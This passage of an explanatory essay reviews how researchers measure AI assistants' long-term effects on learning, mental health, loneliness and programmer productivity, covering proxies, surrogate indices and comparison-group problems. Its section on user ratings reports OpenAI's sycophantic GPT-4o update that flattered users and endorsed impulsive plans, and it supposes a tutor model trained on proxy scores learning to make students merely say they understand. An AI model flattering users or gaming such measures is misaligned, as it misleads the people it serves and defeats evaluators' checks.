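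After 12 months, the Rosie group scored 0.10 points higher on a 21-point anxiety scale (95% confidence interval −0.77 to 0.96) and 0.23 points lower on a 27-point depression scale (−1.05 to 0.59). The intervals rule out an average improvement of much more than one point on either scale. But the median participant started at 2 for anxiety and 3 for depression, which left very little room to improve, so the results don't show that Rosie would fail to help people who are unwell. The Rosie group also earned 50 cents for each question they asked, up to $45, so we can't infer much about how many people would use it unpaid from the 98% who used it in the trial.

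An earlier trial of a therapy chatbot, Therabot, had a much more favourable result. Heinz and colleagues gave it to adults with clinically significant symptoms for four weeks and compared them with people on a waiting list. Depression scores fell 3.5 points more in the Therabot group after four weeks and 3.7 points more after eight. A reader comparing the two trials might conclude that chatbots help for two months and that the benefit is gone within a year.

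Neither the Therabot trial nor the Rosie trial shows an early benefit that later disappeared. Therabot's benefit did not shrink between the fourth and eighth weeks, and the analyses of Rosie over time agreed with its 12-month result. The trials also differed in who took part and what the comparison group received, so comparing them can't establish that benefits fade. Researchers would have to measure the same people repeatedly in the same trial.

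Measuring people frequently over a long period creates more opportunities for false alarms. Among participants who were pregnant when they joined, the Rosie group reported 40% more pregnancy complications at 12 months (95% confidence interval 2% to 92%). The analyses over time didn't confirm this. Norell and colleagues list chance as one possible explanation. Another is that people who asked a chatbot about symptoms became more likely to notice and report them.

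Loneliness might take longer than a few weeks to change. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over 12 months. When people used social chatbots more, they later reported more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation. Chatbot use didn't significantly predict a later decline on a broader measure of social connection, but people who felt less connected later used chatbots more.

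Unlike a single survey, repeated surveys can show which change came first. But PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* rightly points out that an observational study can't settle the cause. Someone who goes through a divorce might start talking to a chatbot within days and feel lonelier months later as shared friends drift away. The chatbot use would come before the loneliness without causing it. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory, and the disagreement between their two measures is a good reason to treat them that way.

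### Skills that people may lose without noticing

People can report a low mood while they are still using a chatbot, but they may not notice a loss of skill, because their work stays good while the assistant is available. To detect the loss, researchers have to test people without the assistant.

The next two experiments did this and reached opposite results. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), 210 undergraduates spent up to 35 minutes learning about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and writing an essay on it. Some were randomly assigned to be allowed to use AI, and 69% of them did. The students allowed to use AI scored 0.25 SD higher than the others on a test without AI immediately afterwards, and 0.27 SD higher a week later. They had used AI mostly to explain difficult ideas, and they spent less time drafting and more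 time reading and looking things up.

A gain that lasts a week is more impressive than one measured immediately, since students forget much of what they cram. But the groups were too small to tell whether the effect grew, stayed the same or shrank somewhat. Contractor and Reyes also found that students who had been allowed AI were more likely to break the rules during the test, which may have raised their scores. They warn that a benefit in this task doesn't imply an overall benefit, because students also use AI to avoid work.

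Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested that kind of use in three experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, and a random group had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already loaded with the solutions. The researchers then removed the sidebar without warning and gave everyone three more problems. The group that had used the AI solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the comparison group solved 73% and skipped 11%.

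Part of that gap came from how the researchers excluded participants. They dropped people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but someone in the AI group who was bad at fractions could pass by copying from the AI. They also dropped people who failed an attention check. Together, these exclusions removed 41 of 163 people from the comparison group and only 6 of 191 from the AI group. This left stronger participants in the comparison group and made the two groups less comparable than random assignment had made them.

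The second experiment fixed the problem by testing everyone on easy fractions before introducing the AI. Among the 585 people who remained, the AI group solved 71% of the final problems and the comparison group 77%, an effect of −0.19 SD (95% confidence interval −0.36 to −0.03). This is less than half the size of the first estimate. The difference in skipping (10% against 7%) was no longer statistically significant. There is therefore fairly good evidence that people do worse just after losing an AI assistant, and weaker evidence that they give up more easily.

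The larger difficulty is that the test came minutes after people lost access to the AI. They may have been out of practice, annoyed, or still in the habit of asking for answers. Annoyance would be gone by the next morning, but a habit repeated every day could do lasting damage. Liu, Christian and colleagues say the harm may build up over months or years, but an experiment of about 15 minutes can't test that.

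Some evidence from routine work points the same way. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. In procedures done without the AI, doctors found at least one growth of the kind that can become cancerous in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods without random assignment, so a change in patients or workload could also explain the drop. But its subjects were experienced doctors who had used the tool for months.

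If a harm accumulates, a longer study needs fewer people. Suppose each week of using AI for homework leaves pupils' unaided skill another 0.01 SD below that of pupils who practise alone. After four weeks, the gap is 0.04 SD, and by the sample-size rule (15.7/d²) a trial needs about 9,800 people per group to detect it. After a school year of 36 weeks, the gap is 0.36 SD, and about 120 people per group are enough. An effect that fades from 0.20 SD to 0.05 SD, by contrast, takes 16 times as many people to detect.

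Most randomised studies of AI have either had people use the AI for a long time or followed up with them long afterwards, but not both.

| Study | Time with the AI | Last measurement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Christian and colleagues | About 10 minutes | Minutes later | Fractions without AI |
| Contractor and Reyes | Up to 35 minutes | 1 week later | Knowledge without AI |
| Luettgau and colleagues | 20 minutes | 2 to 3 weeks later | Well-being |
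| Hackenburg and colleagues | About 14 minutes | 5 to 10 months later | Political opinions |
| Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla | 8 weeks | At the end | Political opinions |
| Rosie trial, reported by Gallagher | 12 months | At the end | Anxiety and depression |

Both of the skills experiments in the table involved less than an hour with an AI. The trial of instructor-designed tools by Li and colleagues was better, because students used the tools for a full term and took exams without AI. But the comparison classes got their own tools the following term, so they couldn't serve as a comparison after that. Waiting lists like this are popular because they make recruitment easier, but they limit how long the comparison can last.

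### What a longer study costs

Every extra month gives participants another chance to drop out. Dropout widens the confidence interval, and because people rarely leave at random, it can also bias the result. Suppose an AI tutor has no effect on test scores, but the weakest 5% of pupils in the AI group get discouraged and miss the final test, while everyone in the comparison group takes it. If scores follow a bell curve, the remaining AI pupils will average 0.11 SD higher than the comparison group. That false gain is nearly twice the average effect in the 141 large school trials.

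In the persuasion study by Hackenburg and colleagues, 2,782 of the 4,055 participants in the experiments on opinions (69%) answered again months later. Return rates were similar for people who had talked to an AI and people who had talked to a human, and the AI's advantage held up under assumptions about who was missing. This is reassuring, but similar return rates don't guarantee that the same kinds of people returned in each group.

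Researchers can avoid much of this by using records that schools and governments already collect. Chetty and colleagues found nearly all the former pupils in tax data, so they didn't need anyone to fill in a questionnaire at 27. AI researchers could ask participants at the start for permission to look up their exam results or employment records later, and the cost per person would be small. But these records leave out some outcomes, such as loneliness, and exam results indicate unaided skill only if pupils sat the exam without AI.

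Contamination also gets worse with time, as people in the comparison group start using AI on their own. If the assistant affects only the people who use it, and by the same amount in both groups, then:

measured effect = effect on users × (share using it in the AI group − share using it in the comparison group)

Suppose the effect on users is a steady 0.20 SD. At the start, 80% of the AI group and 10% of the comparison group use an assistant, so the measured effect is 0.14 SD. A year later, the shares are 90% and 60%, and the measured effect is 0.06 SD. This drop looks like fade-out, even though the assistant helps its users as much as before. Researchers can at least detect this contamination if they ask both groups about their AI use at every follow-up.

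AI use outside a study can also make an effect appear to last. In *Directional AI Advice* (2026), patients could consult a health chatbot through a link that expired straight after their medical visit. Months later, they were visiting doctors about as often as patients who had never had the link, but the chatbot's effect on medical testing persisted. The researchers suggest that using the chatbot once may have changed what patients asked doctors for, or that patients may have gone on to consult other AI tools. Under the first explanation, a single conversation had lasting consequences, while under the second, the effect came from a habit the trial started and might end if patients gave it up.

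AI models can also go out of date before a long study is published. The Rosie trial enrolled its first participants in October 2023, completed its follow-up in December 2025 and reached the medical press in December 2026. Luettgau and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o from May 2024. Long studies will usually describe models that few people still use, and how far their results apply to newer models depends on what has changed since. But they can show what happened to the people who used the old model, which a quick test of the newest one cannot. For example, a pupil who didn't learn fractions because GPT-4o did the homework still won't know them when OpenAI retires the model.

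## Can something quick to measure stand in for the outcome that matters?

Studies that take months or years are expensive, and a company choosing between two versions of an assistant usually wants an answer within weeks. So companies and researchers often measure proxy outcomes instead, such as homework marks as a proxy for learning, or a user's thumbs-up as a proxy for the quality of advice.

A treatment can improve a proxy that normally goes with better outcomes and still make the outcome worse. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox, and *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* illustrates it with a well-known case from medicine. People with a certain kind of irregular heartbeat were more likely to die of heart problems, so regulators approved a drug that made such heartbeats less common. Later trials found that the drug increased deaths from heart problems.

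### When a proxy is valid

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out a condition for a valid proxy: the treatment must affect the final outcome only through the proxy. Let W be 1 for people who have the assistant and 0 for those who don't, S their score on the proxy, and Y their final outcome. Writing E for an average, the condition implies

E[Y | S, W = 1] = E[Y | S, W = 0]

Among people with the same proxy score, those with the assistant must do as well in the end, on average, as those without it.

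Suppose an assistant raises pupils' scores on practice problems by 10 points, and each of those points is worth 0.3 points in the final exam. If practice scores were the only route from the assistant to the exam, exam results would rise by 3 points. But suppose pupils also put in less effort because the assistant does the hard parts, and this costs them 5 exam points whatever their practice score. Then

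effect on the exam = 0.3 × 10 − 5 = −2 points

Practice scores rise by 10 points while exam results fall by 2. The Prentice condition fails because a pupil who scores 70 in practice with the assistant will do 5 points worse in the exam, on average, than one who scores 70 without it. If the lost effort lowered exam results by only 2 points instead of 5, exam results would rise by 1 point, and the gain predicted from practice scores would be three times too large but in the right direction.

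The 0.3 is also uncertain. A school would probably estimate it by checking how much higher past pupils scored in the exam for each extra practice point. But strong pupils do well in both, so part of the 0.3 reflects ability, which the assistant doesn't change. A practice point gained by copying from a chatbot is also probably worth less than one the pupil worked for. If each practice point were worth only 0.1 exam points, the exam loss would be 4 points instead of 2.

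To test the Prentice condition, researchers have to collect final outcomes for people with and without the assistant, which is the work that using a proxy was meant to avoid. That may be one reason *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a guideline for medical researchers, describes Prentice's criteria as conceptually important but of limited use in practice.

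### Combining several early measures

The school in the example went wrong because it measured practice scores and not effort. Suppose it had also recorded how long pupils worked without help, and found that the assistant cut this by 2 hours a week. If each weekly hour is worth 2.5 exam points, then

predicted effect on the exam = 0.3 × 10 + 2.5 × (−2) = −2 points

and the prediction is right. The economists Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, developed this idea into a general method. It needs two sets of data. One is a trial that has early measures but no final outcome yet. The other follows different people for long enough to record both, and doesn't need to include the treatment. Researchers use the second set to learn how well each combination of early measures predicts the final outcome. This prediction is the surrogate index, and they compare its average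 between the two groups in the trial.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian programme from the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. In a randomised trial of 5,445 people in Riverside, the programme raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over nine years. The average over the first six quarters was 11.7 points, so assuming that the early effect would last would have given an estimate nearly double the true figure. The surrogate index gave an estimate of 6.1 points, using employment, earnings and welfare payments from those six quarters, with weights based on data from 13,725 people in three other Californian locations.

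With only one quarter of data, the index gave an estimate of 1.1 points. Athey and colleagues could see that six quarters were enough because they already had all nine years of results, which someone testing a new programme would not have. They suggest building a library of indices that have worked in past trials, so that later researchers know what to measure and how long to wait.

Other tests of the method had more mixed results. *Estimating long term treatment effects* applied it to nine long trials in development economics and found that it understated positive long-term effects by 0.05 SD on average, probably in part because the early measures left something out. An error of that size would matter little for an effect of 0.50 SD, but it would hide most of the 0.06 SD effect of a typical school programme.

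*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) compared the index with two-month results at Netflix. The two agreed on statistical significance about 95% of the time. But if Netflix had relied on the index, it would have launched only 65% of the changes that the two-month results supported, and 21% of its launches would have been changes that those results didn't support. Agreement was still high because most tests show no significant effect. If 20 of the 200 changes were worth launching, Netflix would launch 13 of them and three or four others by mistake, so the index and the two-month results would disagree on about 10 of the 200 tests.

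### Why a new technology is harder to predict

A surrogate index also requires the early measures to predict the final outcome as well in the trial as they did in the older data. Athey and colleagues call this comparability, and illustrate it with online advertising. Clicks are a reasonable proxy for sales if people who click on informative adverts often go on to buy something, but a clickbait advert gets many more clicks without increasing sales.

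AI can break the link between a quick measure and the outcome it stands in for, even where that link held for decades. Before ChatGPT made tailored proposals easy to write, a well-tailored proposal on Freelancer.com predicted that the worker would finish the job. A good take-home essay used to be fair evidence that a student could write. An index with weights estimated from 2019 students would count an essay written by a chatbot as evidence of the student's own skill.

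Online platforms have the most experience with proxies, and their experience is fairly encouraging. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports what 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities agreed on at a workshop. Large platforms run more than 10,000 experiments a year, most of which last no more than a few weeks. The experts thought effects rarely change direction later. They also found it hard to improve on the simplest proxy, the early value of the outcome they care about, such as how many people use the product each day.

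The experts did know of exceptions. When Facebook removed some penalties for clickbait and similar content from the feeds of a random group of users, those users were more active by most measures after a month but less active after two years. The experts also agreed that a surrogate index works well only for experiments like those it was built from, so one built from changes to notifications could mislead a platform about changes to ranking. New products are a particularly difficult case.

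This experience supports some proxies for AI's effects much more than others. The platforms mostly predict later use from earlier use, or later revenue from earlier revenue. A researcher who judges learning from work that students did with a chatbot is instead predicting one kind of outcome from another. A test without AI a week later is much closer to what the platforms do, because it measures the skill itself, only earlier. Platforms can also predict whether people will still be using a product in six months, but that doesn't show whether the product is good for them.

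### Tests that match the lesson too closely

Education researchers have always used tests as proxies for how pupils' lives turn out, because schools can't wait that long to find out. The size of a measured effect depends heavily on who wrote the test. Alan Cheung and Robert Slavin compared 645 studies of reading, mathematics and science programmes and found effects roughly twice as large on tests made by the experimenters as on independent ones, according to Best Evidence Encyclopedia's *Methodological Features and Effect Sizes* (2021). *Mechanisms of Effect Size Differences Between Researcher Developed and Independently Developed Outcomes* (Gilbert and Soland, 2026) estimates the gap at 0.14 SD, based on 54 effects from 32 randomised trials. That is more than twice the average effect in the 141 large school trials.

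Suppose an AI tutor teaches 20 new words. A researcher's test might ask about all 20, while a standard vocabulary test might include one of them or none. The researcher's test would show whether pupils learned the lesson, but the standard test would detect only broader growth in their vocabulary. Gilbert and Soland point out that independent tests can therefore miss real learning. They also found that effects tended to be larger in trials where the gain varied a lot between questions, as it might if researchers had taught the content of a few questions very thoroughly. But this variation accounted for only about 15% of the gap in effects between the two kinds of test.

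The Nigerian trial of Microsoft Copilot found a larger gain on the programme's own test than on the schools' English exam, although the two tests covered different material. The exam result is the better guide for a ministry that wants pupils to know more English.

### Good work with the assistant open

Many AI studies measure the quality of people's work while the assistant is helping them, which is a far more convenient proxy than a test. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested how well this proxy predicts learning among about a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot running on GPT-4, some with a version that gave hints instead of answers, and some with no AI. All then took an exam without AI.

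KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI, but scored 17% lower in the exam. Students with the hint version solved 127% more and did about as well in the exam as those who practised alone. Someone who looked only at the practice results would have recommended either chatbot, although neither improved exam scores and one lowered them.

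The hint version largely avoided the harm, but the hints may not be the whole reason. That version also had the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes, whereas the ordinary chatbot often got the problems wrong. There was no detectable difference in the exam, but a small loss or a small gain is still possible.

*Coach not crutch* (Lira, 2025) found in one experiment that people who practised writing with AI did better both with it and after losing it, so work done with AI does not always overstate what the learner has gained. After a short lesson on professional writing, some of the 2,238 participants practised by rewriting a cover letter with a tool that instantly produced an improved version, and others practised alone. The letters written with AI were better by 1.01 SD. When everyone wrote another letter without AI, those who had practised with it were still ahead by 0.38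 SD, and by 0.41 SD a day later.

Lira suggests that the tool taught by example. In a later experiment, people who only read an AI-written letter improved as much as those who practised with the tool. But GPT-4o graded the letters, and it might favour writers who had picked up an AI's style. Human readers also preferred the letters of people who had practised with AI, but by a smaller margin, picking them 54% of the time, against 50% for people who had practised alone.

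*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews the Turkish trial and several other experiments, including one in which 117 people wrote essays with or without ChatGPT. The table compares the results of the Turkish trial, the essay experiment and the cover-letter experiment.

| Who used what | Work with the assistant | Afterwards, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Turkish students, ordinary chatbot | 48% more problems solved | 17% lower exam scores |
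| Turkish students, hint version | 127% more problems solved | No detectable difference |
| Essay writers, ChatGPT | Better essays | No detectable difference in knowledge gained |
| Cover-letter writers, rewriting tool | 1.01 SD better | 0.38 SD better |

Performance with the assistant improved in every row, while unaided performance fell, stayed about the same or rose. So a gain in assisted work gives little indication of what people learned. Assisted performance is a good outcome to measure if only the work itself matters, as it might for someone who rarely writes cover letters.

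The same problem appears outside experiments. Fan describes records of 3.2 million interactions on a mathematics learning platform. After ChatGPT's release, students did better on unsupervised questions and worse on supervised ones. A school that looked only at the unsupervised scores would have thought its students were learning more. Nobody randomised ChatGPT's release, so other changes may have contributed to these results.

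### Asking people whether it helped

People's own judgments are even quicker to collect. Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, randomly assigned physics students at Harvard to a lecture by an experienced, highly rated instructor or to an active class on the same material. Students in the active class learned more but felt they had learned less. Those in the lecture agreed more strongly that they had enjoyed it and that all their physics courses should be taught that way. The researchers got the same result when they repeated the experiment the following semester, according to The Hechinger Report's *College students often don't know when they're learning*.

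One possible reason is that students take effort as a sign that they aren't learning, and a fluent explanation as a sign that they are. If so, AI assistants could be especially misleading, since they produce fluent explanations on demand. But in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, students felt that they learned more from active sessions than from lectures. The researchers suggest that people who have completed a degree and a year of medical school may be better judges of their own learning.

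Even experienced people can misjudge how much AI helps them. In early 2025 the research organisation METR ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers working on open-source software they knew well. For each of 246 tasks, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI. The programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks had taken 19% longer with AI. On these averages, a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it, and the programmer believed it would have taken about 149 without AI.

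Because the first trial had so few programmers, the size of the slowdown is uncertain (the 95% confidence interval ran from about 2% to 39%), and the estimate applies to the AI tools of early 2025. In METR's later experiment, some programmers were unwilling to work without AI. The first trial's evidence about self-report will stay useful longer than its estimate of the slowdown, because better tools don't make it easier for people to judge how long a task would have taken without them.

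Researchers have little choice but to ask people about loneliness, but they don't have to ask them to estimate a chatbot's effect on it. To answer "Did the chatbot make you less lonely?", people have to guess how lonely they would have been without it. To answer "How lonely have you felt this week?", they only have to report how they felt. Researchers can put this second question to everyone in a randomised trial and compare the answers of people with and without the chatbot.

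Researchers also cannot correct for a standard amount of overconfidence, because people err in both directions. The Turkish students who used AI overestimated how much they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton. In the cover-letter experiment, people who had practised with AI learned more than the others but reported learning about the same amount.

### When users approve of bad advice

Companies also collect approval ratings and run randomised comparisons (A/B tests) to see which version of a product users prefer. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and made it much more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing its release.

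OpenAI later explained how this got past its checks. The company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened other signals that had kept sycophancy in check. Results from its standard tests and from an A/B test with a small share of users looked good. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to go ahead with the release.

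A larger A/B test would not have prevented this, because random assignment gives a fair comparison of how much people like two models, and people apparently did like the new one. Flattery raises approval without improving the advice, so approval stopped being a useful proxy once training made the model more flattering. We don't know how much harm the flattery did, because OpenAI withdrew the update within days and nobody measured what users did with the advice.

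User ratings may be a poor measure of whether a conversation helped. Sharma and colleagues studied Claude.ai conversations and found that users gave higher ratings to those with more potential to distort their beliefs or take over their decisions. This was not an experiment, and the highly rated conversations may have differed in other ways, such as their topics. Ratings are still useful for catching problems that users can easily recognize, such as a rude answer or one that ignored their question, but users are much less able to tell whether a confident answer about, for example, their marriage was right.

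### Replacing the user with a simulation

Testing a model by itself requires no participants, but the results may not carry over to the people who use it. In Bean and colleagues' study of medical advice, the models did well alone but the people using them did not. Bean and colleagues also used language models to simulate the patients. The simulated patients did better than the real ones, and their results didn't predict where real people would fail.

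*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated users on a much larger scale. It has 809 metrics, each describing a helpful or harmful way for an assistant to behave. A language model plays a teenager or an adult in a six-turn conversation with the assistant, and another language model judges how the assistant behaved. Across ten leading models and 48,540 conversations (six per metric for each model), the assistants showed the helpful behaviours in 68.7% of evaluations and avoided the harmful ones in 53.1%.

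In the conversations that outside experts reviewed, their majority verdict matched the automated judge's 83.3% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.667, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge is therefore reasonably good at recognising the behaviours experts have in mind. This agreement doesn't show whether those behaviours help or harm people, and Archiwaranguprok and colleagues write that evaluations must ultimately relate the behaviours to validated human outcomes.

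Agreement with experts doesn't show that a quick measure can stand in for the outcome that matters. When Hardy and Kim had language models rate mathematics lessons, the models that agreed more with trained observers were often worse at predicting how much pupils learned. ImpactBench counts completing a student's task without teaching anything as harmful, and guiding the student's reasoning as helpful. The results from Turkey support this rule, but the cover-letter experiment doesn't, because people learned from a tool that did the rewriting for them.

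ImpactBench is still useful for finding out how a model behaves. If an assistant encourages a simulated teenager to hide an eating disorder, the developer should fix that behavior without waiting for a trial to show that it harms real teenagers. But the scores are weak evidence that a model scoring 70% is better for its users than one scoring 60%.

### Measuring learning from conversations

OpenAI has taken a different approach, based on how real students use ChatGPT. It first ran a randomised trial of study mode, a setting that makes ChatGPT guide students through a problem, with more than 300 college students. The comparison group studied with Google and YouTube, without AI summaries. According to OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026), students offered study mode scored about 15% higher in a microeconomics exam, while the results in neuroscience were inconclusive.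 OpenAI concluded that a single exam was too narrow a measure and announced the Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite, which it developed with the University of Tartu in Estonia and a research group at Stanford.

The suite uses software to pick out moments in conversations where a student could learn something, and to grade how well ChatGPT taught and whether the student succeeded. Other software follows the same student over time and looks for signs such as persistence and planning. Students also take established tests of abilities such as memory and critical thinking, and schools can add exam results where they have them.

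The tests and exam results come closest to the outcomes that matter, if students take the tests and exams without AI. But OpenAI plans to deliver the tests through ChatGPT, and an unsupervised student could open another chatbot to answer them. The measures from conversations are proxies, and they also cover only what students do in ChatGPT. A student who stops asking for help may have given up or may have learned enough to work alone. Persistence is also a doubtful sign of learning, because people who practised writing cover letters with AI learned more than those who practised alone, although they typed about a quarter as much.

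OpenAI also wants to use the suite to improve its models, which could weaken the link between the proxies and learning. An expert at the platforms' workshop gave an example. A company notices that people who are active on day 7 tend to still be active on day 60, so it starts sending everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 goes up, but it no longer predicts activity on day 60 as it did before. Similarly, a model that OpenAI trains to get high marks for teaching might learn to get students to say they understand, whether or not they do.

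### How to check a proxy against people

OpenAI, Tartu and Stanford are validating the suite in a study of nearly 20,000 Estonian students aged 16 to 18 over several months. A study like this can show whether students with better scores on the suite also do better in exams. That would be a weak result by itself, because able students would probably do well on both even if ChatGPT taught them nothing.

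A stronger test is whether *changes* to the assistant that improve the proxy also improve the outcome. Suppose a developer runs 30 trials, each randomly assigning students to one of two versions of a tutor, and records both the proxy and the results of a later exam taken without AI. If the proxy is good, the versions that raise it most should also raise exam results most. Each trial would need 1,570 students per version to have an 80% chance of detecting an exam effect of 0.10 SD, so the 30 trials would need about 94,000 students. The Estonian study had enough students for six such trials.

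Even then, the analysis can go wrong, as Sigerson and colleagues describe. If none of the 30 changes has any effect, chance will still put slightly stronger students in the group with the new version in some trials, and that group will do better on both the proxy and the exam. If the two correlate at 0.6 among students, the estimated effects will also tend to correlate at about 0.6 across the trials, and a useless proxy will look like a good one. Researchers can avoid this by randomly splitting each trial's students in half and estimating the effect on the proxy from one half and the effect on the exam from the other, because chance differences in one half are unrelated to those in the other.

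The number of trials also limits how complicated a proxy can be. Sigerson and colleagues note that learning the weights of a surrogate index from experiments alone takes at least as many long experiments as the index has components. Finding a separate weight for each of ImpactBench's 809 metrics would therefore take at least 809 long trials. Using one overall score, or one score for each of the three domains, would take far fewer, but would assume that ImpactBench's designers weighted the metrics within each score correctly.

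A developer would need to reserve some trials for checking the finished proxy, and to include versions of the assistant that turned out badly. Companies usually stop experiments that are obviously going wrong, so they have much less long-term evidence about harmful changes than about good ones. The developer would also have to repeat some of the trials with new kinds of assistant, because a proxy that works for a tutor answering typed questions may not work for an agent that does the coursework.

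An elaborate instrument should also have to predict the final outcome better than a short test taken without AI a week or two later. For learning, such a test is cheap and easy to understand, and it would have detected the harm in Turkey. There is no equally obvious short test for loneliness or judgment, so new instruments could add more there, but researchers have fewer long trials to check them against.

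## Who can AI users be compared with?

Even with a good measure of learning or loneliness, researchers can't determine an assistant's effect unless they can compare its users with people who don't use it, and such people are becoming scarce. For example, the 4% of Vietnamese 15-year-olds who say they never or almost never use AI for schoolwork are probably unusual in other ways too, so their results are a poor guide to how the rest would have done without AI. A randomised trial avoids this selection bias, but only if people agree to be assigned at random and those assigned to the group without AI don't use it.

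Researchers who run such trials described both difficulties in interviews with Paskov and colleagues. In July and August 2025, the team approached 53 researchers, found through a literature search and personal recommendations, and interviewed the 16 who agreed. Most worked in the United States and only one worked for an AI company, so the interviews may miss problems that arise inside companies. The trials they discussed had a median of 110 participants. With 55 people in each group, a trial has at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is 0.53 standard deviations or larger, even if nobody in the comparison group uses a chatbot.

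The interviewees also differed in what they gave a comparison group "without AI". Some gave it a basic web search, while others gave it different software or access to a human expert. Researchers who choose web search also have to decide whether to include the AI summaries that search engines now show. OpenAI left those summaries out in its trial of study mode, which kept the two groups distinct but made the comparison group's searches less like ordinary ones.

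### Programmers who would not work without AI

METR found in an early-2025 trial that AI slowed experienced programmers down, and it began a larger experiment in August 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they no longer trust the larger experiment's results. Fifty-seven programmers, ten of them from the first trial, listed tasks they planned to do on their own open-source projects. For each of more than 800 tasks, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI.

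The returning programmers took 18% less time on tasks with AI (95% confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new programmers took 4% less time (95% confidence interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so neither result establishes that AI saved time.

The problem was that the experiment left out some programmers and some tasks. More programmers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the experiment for the same reason. One admitted avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to put up with the inconvenience.

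Suppose programmers have 100 tasks that would each take 10 hours by hand. AI saves 5% of the time on 60 of them and 50% on the other 40, so it saves 23% overall. If the programmers keep 30 of the 40 tasks where AI helps most out of a randomized trial, the trial will show a saving of only 11%. That figure is accurate for the 70 tasks that were randomly assigned, but it is too low for the programmers' work as a whole.

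METR therefore considers its estimates likely to be lower bounds on the time AI saved. This assumes that programmers can tell which tasks AI will speed up. They badly misjudged its average effect in the first trial, but they may still be able to rank tasks by how much AI would help. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis of the data, estimates a 12% speed-up on tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially, against 6% across the whole sample. This supports METR's view that its estimates are likely too low, but doesn't show by how much.

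Other problems arose after the tasks were randomly assigned, and these make the comparison itself less fair. Some programmers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they gave up on the longest ones, the tasks they completed would make working without AI look quicker than it is. A programmer who resents working without AI may also work slowly, which could bias the comparison in the opposite direction. Some programmers worked on something else while an AI agent ran, so they struggled to say how long the first task had taken. METR thinks AI probably sped programmers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the increase.

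### What else METR could do

METR is considering several other designs, each with a drawback. Researchers could randomly assign each programmer to use AI for everything or for nothing, which would give people less reason to withhold particular tasks. But even more programmers would probably refuse, and the estimate would be less precise because programmers differ so much. Shorter experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to comply, but they would cover less of what programmers normally do.

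Researchers could also choose one task and give it to everyone. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active work to make a model-training script run faster. All participants used AI and were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

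Comparing people who use a newer AI model with people who use an older one is much easier, because nobody has to give up AI altogether. But this measures only the gain from one model to the next. It doesn't show whether a participant without any AI would have needed 10 hours or 100 to reach the same point. To find the total gain from AI, researchers would have to combine the result with an older study that included people without AI, ideally on the same task.

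Researchers can use a questionnaire to ask people to imagine a comparison group instead of finding one. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI let them do their tasks three times as fast. METR also asked them in three different ways how much more *valuable* their work had become, and the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times. One reason for the gap is that people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as making an interactive dashboard that is nice to have but does little for the project. METR's own staff, who know how badly the programmers in its first trial misjudged AI's effect on their speed, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more willing to answer.

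The survey also gives a rough idea of what a comparison group might cost. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. If researchers had to match that, they would pay $2,900 to someone earning $10,000 a month. A trial needs 1,570 people in the comparison group to detect an effect of 0.10 SD, so compensation alone would cost about $4.6 million for a single month. METR regards these answers as weak evidence because they varied enormously and an AI model guessed the salaries. But it expects such trials to cost more as the extra effort of working without AI grows.

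### Paying people to stop

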